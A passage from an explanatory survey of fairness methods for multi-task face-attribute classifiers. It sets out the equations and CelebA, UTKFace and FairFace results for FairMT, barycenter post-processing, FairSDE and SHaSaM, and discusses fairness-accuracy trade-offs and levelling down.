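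The averages also hide that FairBranch had larger gaps than the single-task networks on some tasks. Roy and colleagues tracked the conflicts during training and found that accuracy conflicts had nearly disappeared by the end, while larger fairness conflicts remained. "Attractive" had few accuracy conflicts with other tasks but many fairness conflicts when gender defined the groups, and "5 o'clock shadow" showed the same pattern with age. Tasks that work well together for accuracy can therefore still conflict on fairness, so developers can't choose fair combinations from accuracy results alone.

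Some measured conflicts may be noise. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Calibrated Gradient-based Multi-Task Learning* that gradients vary so much that it can be unclear whether two tasks conflict. This noise probably affects fairness gradients more than accuracy gradients, because a batch may contain only a few faces from the smaller group.

Papers on this subject do not always use "fair" to mean fair across demographic groups. In *From Gradient Volume to Shapley Fairness*, for example, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) rebalance conflicting gradients so that no task dominates the others. Their "fairness" is between tasks, and a network could achieve it while making far more errors on women than on men.

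### How a head enlarges a small difference

If the shared features have exactly the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions of any head that uses only those features. In practice, training only brings the distributions close together. Suppose one shared feature is 0.51 for every woman and 0.49 for every man. A head that outputs this value as its score has a gender gap of 0.02. A head that predicts "smiling" whenever the value is above 0.50 labels all the women as smiling and none of the men.

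*Deep Fair Learning* proves a limit on how far heads can enlarge such differences. Let $D$ be the squared distance covariance between the features and the group, $p$ one group's share of the photographs, and $M$ a cap on how sharply a head may react to changes in the features. The gap in average score between two groups then satisfies

$$\text{gap}\le\frac{M}{2p(1-p)}\sqrt{D}$$

Because of the square root, cutting $D$ to a quarter only halves the limit. The limit is also weaker when the groups differ in size. The fraction is $2M$ when the groups are equally large and about $5.6M$ when one group makes up a tenth of the photographs. For yes-or-no answers, the limit needs a further term, because a hard threshold makes a head's output change as sharply as possible.

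In the paper's experiments with tables, text and images, the fairness gains mostly remained when a new head replaced the original one and learned the same task without a penalty. A multi-task network needs features that are fair for several tasks, because its heads use the same features to predict different attributes. According to *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021), no shared features can guarantee equalized odds for two different tasks while allowing accurate predictions of both, except in trivial cases.

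Shared features cannot enforce fairness by themselves, so each head's predictions have to be checked during training. Suppose 60 per cent of the smiling women and 40 per cent of the smiling men in a set of photographs are young. Features that support accurate predictions of both smiling and youth also allow a head that predicts "smiling" only for people who are both smiling and young. Its true positive rate would be 0.6 for women and 0.4 for men. Preventing this through the features would mean removing information that the "Young" head needs. Fair heads are still possible with these features, since error-free predictions satisfy equalized odds on every task.

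### Penalising only the lagging group

Hu and colleagues designed FairMT to do this for many tasks at once. They also wanted to avoid levelling down, so their penalty is meant to help the lagging group without holding back the leading one. For a yes-or-no attribute, training compares each group with the highest true positive rate and the lowest false positive rate that any group achieves. The violation on task $t$ is

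$$\psi_t=\frac12\left[\max_g\left(\text{TPR}_{\text{best}}-\text{TPR}_g\right)^2+\max_g\left(\text{FPR}_g-\text{FPR}_{\text{best}}\right)^2\right]$$

A smile classifier might have true positive rates of 0.95 for group A and 0.85 for group B, and false positive rates of 0.05 and 0.10. Group A is the reference for both rates, and the violation is (0.10² + 0.05²) / 2 = 0.00625. If the developer wants only equal opportunity, the violation is only the squared gap in true positive rates, 0.10² = 0.01. For age in years, the reference is the group with the smallest average error. Each task's violation excludes photographs without a label for that task, so developers can combine datasets with different labels.

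This measure's value is not really one-sided, because the largest shortfall from the best group is the difference between the best and worst groups, as in an ordinary gap measure. If group A's true positive rate fell to 0.85, the first square would drop to zero, as it would if group B's rate rose to 0.95. The penalty is one-sided only if the program treats the best rate as a constant when it computes the gradient, so that the penalty pushes group B's rate up and leaves group A's alone. The paper's definition does not mention this condition. Even with it, if group A's results get worse for another reason, group B has a lower rate to match in the next round.

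### Putting the most pressure on the worst tasks

FairMT then combines the violations of all tasks into one number. A plain average would let many small gaps hide a large one, so Hu and colleagues give each task a fairness weight $w_t$ that depends on its violation. The weights add up to 1 and maximise

$$\sum_t w_t\psi_t-\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_t w_t^2$$

The first sum is largest when the worst task has all the weight, while the second discourages such concentration. The number $\mu$ sets the balance between them. The solution has a simple form:

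$$w_t=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\psi_t}{\mu}-c\right)$$

where $c$ is whatever constant makes the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a developer wants equal opportunity, and three tasks have gaps in true positive rates of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The tasks' violations are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, and dividing these by $\mu=0.1$ gives 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1.

1. If all three tasks had positive weights, they would add up to 1.4 − 3$c$, so $c$ would be about 0.13. The third task's weight would then be negative, so the rule sets it to zero.
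2. The other two weights add up to 1.3 − 2$c$, so $c$ is 0.15.
3. The weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

| Fairness weight | Gap of 0.30 | Gap of 0.20 | Gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu=0.05$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $\mu=0.1$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| $\mu=1$ | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The weights depend heavily on $\mu$. Squared gaps are small, so with $\mu=1$ the rule is close to a plain average. With $\mu=0.05$, one task gets all the weight until its gap has shrunk enough for the next task to receive some. A task with zero weight can become less fair without penalty until its violation is large enough to receive weight.

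The developer sets a limit for the combined violation. Training increases a multiplier on the fairness term while the violation is above the limit, and reduces the multiplier towards zero while the violation is below it. The developer therefore chooses one limit and $\mu$ instead of a separate penalty weight for each of 29 tasks.

### Taking the heads into account

Hu and colleagues criticise earlier methods for constraining only the shared layers. In FairMT, the fairness term also trains each head, but a plain penalty on each task's outputs already does this. FairMT adds a way of setting the task weights in the shared layers that depends on the heads.

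FairMT builds on MGDA, a method for finding a step that improves every task. MGDA uses the shortest weighted average of the tasks' accuracy gradients. For gradients (3, 1) and (−2, 1), the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, and the average is (0, 1). A step against this average lowers both losses by the same amount. FairMT does the same calculation but includes the gradient of the fairness term.

Computing the full gradient for every task is slow, so FairMT approximates each one from the task's head. It multiplies the head's weights by the average rate at which the loss changes as the head's score rises. Suppose the weights are (1, 0) for "Smiling" and (0.8, 0.6) for "Young", and the average rates are 0.5 and −0.5. The approximate gradients are then (0.5, 0) and (−0.4, −0.3). Their dot product is −0.2, and the negative sign indicates a conflict. The two heads use similar features, but reducing their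 losses would require changing those features in roughly opposite directions.

As printed, the approximation can make a task look fully trained when its predictions could still improve. With the usual loss for yes-or-no attributes, the change for one face is the predicted probability minus the label (1 or 0). If the model predicts a 0.6 probability of smiling for a smiling face and 0.4 for an unsmiling one, the changes are −0.4 and +0.4, which average to zero. A head that predicts the right share of smiles overall will always have an average near zero. This affects only the task weights, because FairMT still updates the network with full gradients.

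### FairMT on CelebA

Hu and colleagues tested FairMT on 29 CelebA attributes, once with age (young or old) as the protected attribute and once with gender. MGDA and GradNorm balance the tasks without a fairness term. LNL trains the model to make the protected attribute hard to predict from its features, and UFaTE penalises statistical dependence between the features and that attribute. The table gives averages over the tasks, in per cent.

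| | Accuracy, age groups | Equalized odds violation, age | Accuracy, gender groups | Equalized odds violation, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 87.7 | 11.4 | 87.7 | 22.5 |
| GradNorm | 84.8 | 9.4 | 84.8 | 19.4 |
| LNL | 80.8 | 7.8 | 79.7 | 13.6 |
| UFaTE | 76.4 | 6.8 | 75.4 | 12.2 |
| FairMT | 88.4 | 3.4 | 88.1 | 6.4 |

Compared with MGDA, FairMT reduced the violation by about 70 per cent for both protected attributes and had slightly higher average accuracy. The gap in true positive rates alone fell further, from 10.4 to 2.0 per cent for age and from 22.3 to 3.9 per cent for gender. LNL and UFaTE also narrowed the gaps, but their accuracy was 7 to 12 points lower than MGDA's. These are by far the largest improvements on faces among the multi-task methods discussed here.

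The comparison includes no single-task network, so it does not test whether sharing helped. MGDA's accuracy is identical in both tests while FairMT's differs, which suggests that Hu and colleagues trained a separate FairMT network for each protected attribute. The results do not show whether one network could have small gaps for age and gender at once. The accuracies are also lower than the 92.1 per cent that an older network averaged over all 40 CelebA attributes, although the averages cover different tasks.

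Hu and colleagues say that FairMT improves fairness without reducing performance, but the CelebA figures support this only on average. An average gain of 0.4 points over 29 tasks could come from 28 tasks gaining 0.6 points each and one losing 5. The figures also combine all groups, so they do not show whether the better-served group kept its accuracy, which the one-sided penalty was supposed to ensure.

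Even on average, FairMT does not always do better. The paper's other face tests cover facial expressions and small muscle movements, with age, gender or ethnicity as the protected attribute. FairMT did slightly worse than MGDA in two of nine comparisons. With ethnicity groups, its accuracy in recognising seven expressions was 59.4 per cent against 59.5. With age groups, its agreement score for estimating how pleasant and how intense an emotion was came to 68.9 against 69.3. In a test of rating the toxicity of website comments, with groups defined by religion, the score fell from 72.0 to 71.1. These losses are small next to the fairness gains.

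A smaller experiment, on one muscle movement and the intensity of emotion, tested the parts of the method separately. Adding the weighting rule to ordinary multi-task training improved fairness, and replacing MGDA's calculation with the version that accounts for heads improved both fairness and performance. It is unclear how much each part contributed to the results on CelebA.

### Correcting the scores after training

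A developer can also leave the network unchanged and adjust its scores to reduce bias. The output heads cannot bring the bias back because this correction comes after them. *Fairness in Multi-Task Learning via Wasserstein Barycenters* (Hu, Ratz and Charpentier, 2023) presents such a method for networks that predict both numbers and yes-or-no attributes.

The method enforces a strict form of demographic parity. The usual form may hold at a threshold of 0.5 and fail at 0.7. Here the scores must have the same distribution in every group, so parity holds at all thresholds. The method corrects each score in three steps:

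1. Find the person's rank within their own group.
2. Look up the score at the same rank in every group.
3. Average these scores, weighted by the size of the groups.

With $F_s$ for the function that turns a score into a rank in group $s$, $Q_{s'}$ for the function that turns a rank back into a score in group $s'$, and $\pi_{s'}$ for that group's share of the population, the corrected score is

$$g_{\text{fair}}(x,s)=\sum_{s'}\pi_{s'}\,Q_{s'}\big(F_s(g(x,s))\big)$$

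Suppose women and men are equally common, a woman with a smiling score of 0.7 ranks above 80 per cent of women, and a man with a score of 0.5 ranks above 80 per cent of men. Both receive a corrected score of 0.6.

The new distribution is called a Wasserstein barycenter. The Wasserstein distance measures how far scores must move to turn one distribution into another, and the barycenter is the distribution that minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to the groups' distributions. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier prove that, starting from the best possible predictions, no other predictions with equal distributions across groups have a smaller squared error. People keep their order within their own group. The proof requires scores without ties, so in practice the method adds a tiny random number to each score. To estimate the distributions, it needs extra photographs with group labels, though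 not task labels. It also needs a group label for every person it classifies.

The researchers tested the method on tabular data, not faces. One network used data on 58,650 people in California to predict each person's income and whether they had moved house, with gender as the protected attribute. The researchers compared the shares of the two groups at or below each predicted score and used the largest difference as their measure of unfairness. For income, the correction reduced unfairness from 0.109 to 0.018, while the squared error rose only from 0.548 to 0.558. On records of criminal defendants, with ethnicity as the protected attribute, unfairness in predicting reoffending fell from 0.289 to 0.052. The AUC fell from 0.742 to 0.727 for reoffending and from 0.686 to 0.649 for violent reoffending.

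The uncorrected multi-task and single-task networks were about equally unfair on income and both reoffending tasks. On the moving-house task, unfairness was 0.080 for the multi-task network and 0.042 for the single-task network, but the results varied between runs and the task weights favoured income.

Like other forms of demographic parity, the correction adds errors when an attribute really is more common in one group, as stubble is among men. It can also add errors to age estimates. If the median woman in the photographs is 30 and the median man is 40, the correction would change accurate estimates of their ages to 35 for both. Hu, Ratz and Charpentier call their choice of demographic parity quite restrictive and present it as a first step towards other definitions of fairness.

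Parity is easier to defend for a label like CelebA's "Attractive" because, unlike error-rate measures, it does not depend on the annotators' taste being correct.

In Roy and colleagues' CelebA tests, the barycenter method's average accuracy was 5.1 points below that of single-task networks when groups were defined by gender and 8.0 points below when they were defined by age. Its equalized odds violations were 0.3 and 0.7 points larger. This is not surprising, because equalising how often each group gets a label can make the groups' error rates less equal.

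### Similar predictions instead of equal groups

Ding and colleagues define fairness without using demographic groups. Their definition comes from individual fairness, which requires similar cases to receive similar predictions. A Lipschitz condition makes this precise by limiting how much two predictions may differ relative to the distance between the cases.

Their version for multi-task networks compares predictions across tasks. With $p_i(x)$ for the score of case $x$ on task $i$ and $p_j(y)$ for the score of case $y$ on task $j$, the bias is the average amount by which the difference exceeds a tolerance $\delta$:

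$$\text{Bias}=E\big[\max(0,\ |p_i(x)-p_j(y)|-\delta)\big]$$

If the scores are 0.9 and 0.3 and the tolerance is 0.275, the pair adds 0.325 to the total. In the final test, the program draws the two cases at random and does not check whether they are similar.

This would be a strange measure for face attributes. A network that correctly gave a smiling person 0.95 for "Smiling" and someone without glasses 0.05 for "Eyeglasses" would count as biased, while one that gave every face 0.5 on every task would count as unbiased. A low score also doesn't show whether error rates are equal for women and men or across ethnic groups.

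Ding and colleagues mainly object to how earlier studies compared methods. Those studies derived the tolerance from the distances between cases in each network's own features, so a network that spread its features further apart had a looser tolerance. On hospital records from the MIMIC-III database, the tolerances ranged from 0.275 to 0.416 across four methods. A difference of 0.45 between two predictions exceeds the lowest tolerance by 0.175 but the highest by only 0.034. A method could therefore look fairer without changing its predictions. Ding and colleagues propose using the same tolerance for every method on a given dataset. They prove that the ranking of two methods can change only if their scores under the shared tolerance differ by no more than the combined shift in their tolerances.

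They also offer a training method, ReLiF, which penalises such differences. Its best result was on photographs of indoor scenes, where the tasks were to label objects and estimate depth and surface direction. ReLiF had a bias of 0.006, against 0.214 for the next best method, and performed about as well on the tasks. But for depth and surface direction, the score was the average size of the network's internal features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, rather than a prediction. The result therefore shows mainly that ReLiF made these internal values more alike across tasks.

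The results on hospital records were mixed. For MIMIC-III, the shared tolerance was 0.275, almost the same as the one produced by ReLiF's own features. GradNorm still had less bias than ReLiF, 0.193 against 0.224, but did worse on its weakest task. On a second hospital database, the shared tolerance moved CATS from last to first of seven methods, while ReLiF stayed fifth.

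## What fairness costs in accuracy, and which groups pay

Narrowing a gap between groups on one task can lower accuracy on that task. It can also make another task less accurate or less fair, or widen the gap for another protected attribute. For example, if a network predicts smiling and glasses, and testers compare women with men and young people with old people, they have two error rates and four gaps to track.

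Of the three trade-offs, only the one between tasks is specific to multi-task networks, because it comes from the shared layers. Developers can avoid it by training separate networks. If they instead balance the tasks by accuracy alone, they may choose a balance that is bad for fairness, as Wang and colleagues showed with 10,000 runs on census data.

### When the data force a loss of accuracy

Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, worked out when a narrower gap must cost accuracy. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be a program's error rates for two groups. It beats a rival with error rates $e_A'$ and $e_B'$ if

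$$e_A\le e_A',\qquad e_B\le e_B',\qquad |e_A-e_B|\le|e_A'-e_B'|$$

and at least one of these is a strict improvement. The programs that no other program beats form the fairness-accuracy frontier. Its shape depends on what the input reveals about each group.

In one example, a program's only input is a yes-or-no cue, such as whether the corners of the mouth are raised when the task is to detect a smile. The cue is right for three quarters of group A and two thirds of group B. Following it is the most accurate rule for both groups, so the only way to narrow the accuracy gap is to follow it less often.

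| Share of answers reversed at random | Error, group A (%) | Error, group B (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 33.3 | 8.3 |
| A quarter | 37.5 | 41.7 | 4.2 |
| Half | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

All three rows are on the frontier, although each row is worse for both groups than the one above it. Liang and colleagues call such inputs group-skewed, because group A has the lower error even under the rule that is best for group B.

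Inputs are group-balanced if each group has a lower error rate than the other under its own best rule. Suppose group A's best rule has error rates of 10 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B, and group B's best rule has error rates of 25 per cent for A and 12 per cent for B. Applying B's rule to a random 61 per cent of photographs and A's rule to the rest gives both groups an error rate of about 19 per cent. Closing the gap here moves errors from one group to the other. According to the published version, *Algorithm Design* (2026), making both groups' results worse for the sake of fairness is justified if and only if the inputs are group-skewed.

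If the input reveals a person's group, a program can in effect apply a different rule to each group, so the most accurate program gives both groups their lowest possible error. Narrowing any remaining gap then means adding errors for the better-served group, with no benefit to the other. Photographs of faces come close to this case when gender is the protected attribute, because faces reveal it clearly. An ideal smile classifier would therefore hardly ever have to give up accuracy for women to improve it for men.

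Mittelstadt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by examining how developers select models. If a model can treat groups differently and the developer asks for the most accurate version with equal rates, levelling down is often optimal. They expect it not to happen when the model is too simple to treat the groups differently, or when model selection fails.

### When the loss comes from the model

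Real networks learn from limited data and fall short of this ideal. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguished unfairness caused by the data from unfairness caused by the model. They estimated the highest accuracy any classifier could reach at a given level of equalized odds. On census and criminal defendant records, the best existing methods came close to this limit.

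The researchers then erased 10 per cent of the inputs for one group and up to 70 per cent for the other. This lowered the limit itself, so no training method could have avoided the loss. Underexposed photographs of one group might have the same effect in face classification, but the study used only tabular data. The researchers also trained and tested on the same records to remove sampling error, so results on new people could be further from the limit.

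*FACT* (2020) estimates that on the census data, accuracy has to fall only when the equalized odds gap is below 0.01. This is probably optimistic, because the estimate uses only each group's error counts, and Wang, Gao and colleagues found that such estimates allow results no real classifier could produce. But it fits Prost and colleagues' results. Their MMD penalty nearly closed the false positive gap with little loss of accuracy, so most of the accuracy lost with their correlation penalty was avoidable.

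The way a developer combines error and the gap between groups can also create an apparent trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, point out that most fairness penalties minimise a weighted sum of error and gap, which can miss good compromises.

| | Error | Gap | Weighted sum | Larger weighted term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
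| Network 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Network 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last two columns use weights of 0.5. No choice of weights gives network 2 the lowest sum, so a developer who tried many penalty weights would find only the two extremes. Wei and Niethammer instead minimise the larger of the two weighted terms, which selects network 2. (A program that chose between networks 1 and 3 by coin toss for each photograph would do better still, with 0.5 for error and at most 0.5 for the gap, but few developers would want random answers.)

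Limited data can also unintentionally shift errors between groups. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) studied one linear model that serves two groups and minimises a weighted sum of their errors, $\lambda e_A+(1-\lambda)e_B$. If group A makes up 90 per cent of the population, a developer might set $\lambda$ to 0.9 to count people equally or to 0.5 to count groups equally. Estimating the model from a small sample may barely raise this sum while increasing one group's error and reducing the other's. When the groups differ greatly and little is known about their characteristics, Fallah and colleagues recommend collecting similar numbers of examples from each. Their analysis covers linear models and, approximately, simple classifiers such as logistic regression, but not deep networks.

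### Methods that made both groups worse off

Zietlow and colleagues explain why fairness methods designed for simple models can fail on faces. They divide each group's error into label noise $N$, bias $B$ (error from a model that cannot fit the data) and variance $V$ (error from learning on one particular sample of photographs). The gap is then

$$|(N_A+B_A+V_A)-(N_B+B_B+V_B)|\approx|V_A-V_B|$$

For a large network, the bias term is close to zero. The noise term is zero in this analysis, because face datasets usually give each photograph one label and treat it as correct. That leaves variance, which a penalty calculated on the training photographs cannot measure.

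One study tested existing fairness methods on 13 CelebA labels, with gender as the protected attribute. All the methods, whether they used a multi-task network or single-task networks, lowered average accuracy for both women and men compared with the same network trained without the method. Fairness scores improved because accuracy fell more for the gender that had been classified more accurately.

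Their own method adds artificial faces, which an image generator makes by blending similar faces with the same label. With 10,000 training photographs and 32 labels, it raised overall accuracy from 89.4 to 89.6 per cent and worst-group accuracy from 85.7 to 85.9. But the gap in true positive rates widened from 23.2 to 24.7 points.

Researchers found a trade-off between fairness and accuracy when they divided women and men into four groups by sex and whether each person had the attribute. With about 160,000 training photographs, a version that generated extra faces for the worst-served group raised that group's accuracy from 61.7 to 68.1 per cent. The gap in true positive rates between women and men fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points, but overall accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.8 per cent.

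### Choosing between a shared model and a group's own

In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to narrow gaps between groups without reducing any group's accuracy. Their method, FairSDE, trains separate networks for each task and works in four steps.

1. Train an ordinary network on everyone.
2. Train a second network to produce features that separate both the labels and the demographic groups. A demographic head predicts the group, and further losses pull each face towards others with the same group and label.
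3. Give each group its own output layer on top of these features, trained only on that group's photographs. The features and this layer form the group's "expert".
4. For each group, use validation photographs, which were not part of the training set, to choose between the ordinary network and the expert.

One version of step 4 picks whichever is more accurate for each group. Another looks for a small gap. With $\alpha_a$ for the accuracy in group $a$ and $p_a$ for its share of the population, it minimises

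$$\Delta-\lambda\sum_a p_a\alpha_a\qquad\text{with}\quad \alpha_a\ge\alpha_a^{\text{ordinary}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest gap between groups and $\lambda$ sets how much overall accuracy counts.

The second rule can withhold an improvement from the better-served group. In one run on eye scans for glaucoma, with gender as the protected attribute, the ordinary network had AUCs of 80.5 and 82.0 per cent for the two groups, and the experts had 82.2 and 83.1. Under the rule, the first group was assigned its expert and the second kept the ordinary network. This narrowed the gap to 0.15 points, but the second group missed a gain of 1.1 points that would not have lowered the first group's AUC. Tan and colleagues count this as harmless because they compare each group's result only with the ordinary network.

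They also tested FairSDE on CelebA's "Straight Hair" label, with gender as the protected attribute. GroupDRO puts more training weight on the group with the higher loss, and FSCL+ removes group information from the features. "Decoupled" uses the ordinary features with a separate output layer for each group. The figures are averages over three runs. The paper reports the worst-group accuracy and the accuracy gap between groups, which add up to the accuracy of the better-served group.

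| Accuracy (%) | All faces | Worse-served group | Better-served group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.28 | 77.60 | 83.92 | 6.32 |
| Decoupled | 81.40 | 77.70 | 84.05 | 6.35 |
| FSCL+ | 81.69 | 78.35 | 84.08 | 5.73 |
| GroupDRO | 79.63 | 78.35 | 80.55 | 2.20 |
| FairSDE | 82.54 | 79.16 | 84.96 | 5.80 |

(A second table in the paper lists 91.14 per cent accuracy for Decoupled. That figure, along with the worst-group accuracy and gap beside it, repeats another method's results for smiling and is almost certainly a copying error.)

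GroupDRO has by far the smallest gap, mostly because accuracy fell by 3.4 points for the better-served group, while it rose by 0.75 points for the worse-served group. The overall accuracies imply that the better-served group made up about 58 per cent of the photographs, which matches the share of women in CelebA. GroupDRO therefore made about 30 fewer mistakes on men and 200 more on women per 10,000 photographs. FSCL+ helped the worse-served group just as much without harming the other. FairSDE improved accuracy for both groups but narrowed the gap by only half a point.

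On "Smiling", GroupDRO narrowed the gap from 2.04 to 0.88 points, but accuracy for the better-served group fell from 92.7 to 91.9 per cent. FairSDE again improved accuracy for both groups, with a gap of 1.71 points. It also improved both groups in two tests on UTKFace, one predicting gender with ethnicity (White or not) as the protected attribute and the other with those roles reversed.

FairSDE is meant to leave no group worse off than an ordinary network would, but this means less if the ordinary network is weak. On UTKFace, the ordinary network classified gender with 81.7 per cent accuracy and FairSDE with 84.2 per cent, while Sundriyal's multi-task network reached 98.5 per cent. FairSDE's error rate was therefore about ten times that of Sundriyal's network, although the studies split the data differently, and Tan and colleagues used small images and no pretraining. FairSDE's protection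 against harm also depends on the validation photographs being similar to those it later classifies.

FairSDE needs to know each person's group to choose an expert. Tan and colleagues argue that this is practical in medicine, where records routinely include sex and age. This requirement is harder to justify elsewhere. In US lending, for example, Fallah and colleagues note that the law is commonly read as forbidding different models for different groups.

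### Narrowing one gap and widening another

Reducing bias for one protected attribute can increase it for another. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Group Fairness with Multiple Sensitive Attributes in Federated Foundation Models*, using federated learning, in which several participants train a model on their own data and share only its updated weights. They adapted CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, to detect smiles in CelebA, with gender and age as the protected attributes. The table gives demographic parity gaps, not gaps in error rates.

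| Bias reduced for | Accuracy | Gender gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.879 | 0.193 | 0.072 |
| Gender | 0.867 | 0.004 | 0.105 |
| Age | 0.854 | 0.264 | 0.063 |
| Both | 0.841 | 0.131 | 0.052 |

Treating gender alone reduced the gender gap by 0.189 but increased the age gap by 0.033. Treating age alone reduced the age gap by only 0.009 and increased the gender gap by 0.071. Treating both narrowed both gaps but lowered accuracy by almost 4 points, and much of the gender gap remained.

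Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when predicting attractiveness on CelebA and age on FairFace, where the protected attributes were gender and ethnicity. In all six tests across the three tasks, treating one attribute widened the gap for the other, though in two of them by 0.002 or less. Treating both attributes narrowed both gaps in every task.

The setting may have exaggerated the conflict. The study simulated five participants, and the link between gender and smiling varied widely among them, even changing direction. Without any treatment, the equalized odds violation for gender was 0.386, at least five times that of Tan and colleagues' ordinary network on the same label. Training lasted only two or four rounds, and the paper doesn't report how much the results varied between runs, so the smallest changes could be due to chance. Each model also had only one task, so the study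 couldn't test for conflicts between tasks.

### Have methods for one task caught up?

Newer methods that train a separate network for each task have reported results as good as those of multi-task methods. *SHASAM* (Majee and Iyer, 2026) selects the most informative faces for each training step. If the task is to detect smiling and the protected attribute is gender, a step might start with 16 smiling women. SHASAM then adds the 16 smiling men whose faces are least similar to theirs in the network's representation, and the 16 unsmiling women whose faces are most similar. This balances the batch and makes gender useless for telling smiling women from unsmiling women.

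The loss then compares every face in the batch with these three sets. With $s_{\text{start}}$, $s_{\text{same}}$ and $s_{\text{other}}$ for its greatest similarity to a face among the smiling women, smiling men and unsmiling women, the face adds

$$\max\big(\min(s_{\text{start}},\,s_{\text{other}})-s_{\text{same}},\;0\big)$$

If the similarities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, the face adds 0.2. Training can remove that 0.2 by making the network's features more alike for smiling men and smiling women, or less alike for smiling and unsmiling women.

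The table compares ordinary training with the best version of SHaSaM on the same kind of network. All figures are percentages for CelebA, averaged over three runs.

| Task and protected attribute | Equalized odds violation, ordinary → SHaSaM | Accuracy, ordinary → SHaSaM |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive, gender | 27.8 → 5.5 | 79.6 → 81.3 |
| Attractive, age | 16.8 → 9.9 | 79.8 → 79.6 |
| Big Nose, gender | 17.6 → 3.3 | 84.0 → 84.7 |
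| Big Nose, age | 14.7 → 3.9 | 84.5 → 87.0 |
| Bags Under Eyes, gender | 15.0 → 2.6 | 83.9 → 85.8 |
| Bags Under Eyes, age | 12.7 → 1.6 | 83.8 → 84.4 |
| Attractive, gender and age together | 31.3 → 14.6 | 79.5 → 79.5 |

SHaSaM reduced the violation by an average of 81 per cent for gender and 65 per cent for age over the three tasks. FairMT, a multi-task method, reduced it by about 70 per cent for both. These figures don't show which method is better. Majee and Iyer chose three attributes that correlate strongly with gender and age, while FairMT's figures are averages over 29 attributes. SHaSaM was compared with an ordinary single-task network, and FairMT with a multi-task one. The two papers may also combine true and false positive gaps differently.

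Results on UTKFace can't be compared directly either, because Majee and Iyer trained on two to four times as many men as women in one ethnicity group and reversed the ratio in the other, while Tan and colleagues report no such change.

Majee and Iyer also predicted "Big Nose" and "Bags Under Eyes" together, with gender as the protected attribute. The fairness violation fell from 12.9 to 2.2 per cent, and accuracy fell from 72.6 to 71.8 per cent. They give one accuracy for the pair, so it is unclear which task lost accuracy. They do not report accuracy by group, so levelling down remains possible. None of the methods they compare with is presented as multi-task. The most direct comparison on CelebA is still Roy and Ntoutsi's, in which separate networks trained for fairness were both fairer and more accurate on average than the shared ones.

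### Is a narrower gap always progress?

People who agree on all the measurements can still disagree about which network is best. Liang and colleagues describe three positions. An egalitarian wants the smallest gap between groups, a Rawlsian (after the philosopher John Rawls) wants the best result for the worst-served group, and a utilitarian wants the fewest errors overall. Tan and colleagues add the requirement that no group does worse than under ordinary training. These positions lead to different choices among the five "Straight Hair" results.

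| Position | Preferred method | Is GroupDRO better than ordinary training? |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | GroupDRO | Yes |
| Rawlsian | FairSDE | Yes |
| Utilitarian | FairSDE | No |
| No group harmed | FairSDE, FSCL+ or Decoupled | No |

The egalitarian view has some support. Fallah and colleagues note that people see large, systematic gaps in error rates as unfair, and that such gaps may break anti-discrimination law. Liang and colleagues, who take no side, cite an experiment in which 31 per cent of participants preferred a more equal division of money even when it left everyone with less. If fairness meant equal true positive rates, a strict egalitarian would have to count Zietlow and colleagues' artificial faces as a step backwards, because the gap in those rates between women and men grew even though accuracy improved for both.

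Tan and colleagues base their no-harm rule on medical ethics, which requires doctors to do good and avoid harm. Zietlow and colleagues argue that methods that reduce accuracy for every group should not be used where any group's accuracy is a primary concern. They recommend collecting more photographs of the worst-served group instead. FairMT's one-sided penalty is also meant to avoid such losses in accuracy.

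However, a strict no-harm rule can protect an existing advantage. In the group-balanced example above, group A starts with a 10 per cent error rate and group B with 30 per cent. Moving both to 19 per cent would help B more than it hurt A, but the rule forbids it. Mittelstadt and colleagues would allow the change, since group A's loss helps group B. The conflict should be rarer for gender groups in photographs, where a good enough network could serve both groups without reducing accuracy for either.

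## Training data, labels and the law on classifying faces

Most of the methods so far change how a network learns from its photographs, but changing the photographs can have a larger effect. In one experiment, a network trained on one face collection classified gender almost as accurately for women as for men. A network of the same design, trained on another collection, was 32 percentage points less accurate for women.

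### One network design, four training sets

Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) ran this experiment to test their new dataset, FairFace. It has 108,501 photographs, mostly from Flickr, with similar numbers from seven ethnicity groups (labelled "race" in the dataset): White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Kärkkäinen and Joo avoided relying on celebrities and politicians, who may be more attractive or older than most people and are often photographed professionally. They first labelled 7,125 random faces, used them to estimate the ethnic mix of each country's photographs, and adjusted how many they took from each country. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped collecting from the United States and Europe.

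They then trained the same convolutional network, ResNet-34, on FairFace, UTKFace, CelebA and LFWA+, which consists of newspaper photographs. For testing, they collected about 21,000 other faces from tweets, news outlets and pictures of protests and other events. The table shows how accurately the network classified gender for groups defined by gender and ethnicity. The last two columns give the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy for any ethnicity.

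| Training set | Photographs | Accuracy, women (%) | Accuracy, men (%) | Spread across ethnicities, women | Spread across ethnicities, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 108,501 | 95.0 | 95.9 | 5.4 | 11.8 |
| FairFace, reduced | 9,000 | 92.1 | 92.7 | – | – |
| UTKFace | about 20,000 | 84.3 | 93.1 | 13.4 | 13.7 |
| LFWA+ | about 13,000 | 62.0 | 94.3 | 25.2 | 16.2 |
| CelebA | about 200,000 | 94.7 | 82.9 | 10.2 | 27.1 |

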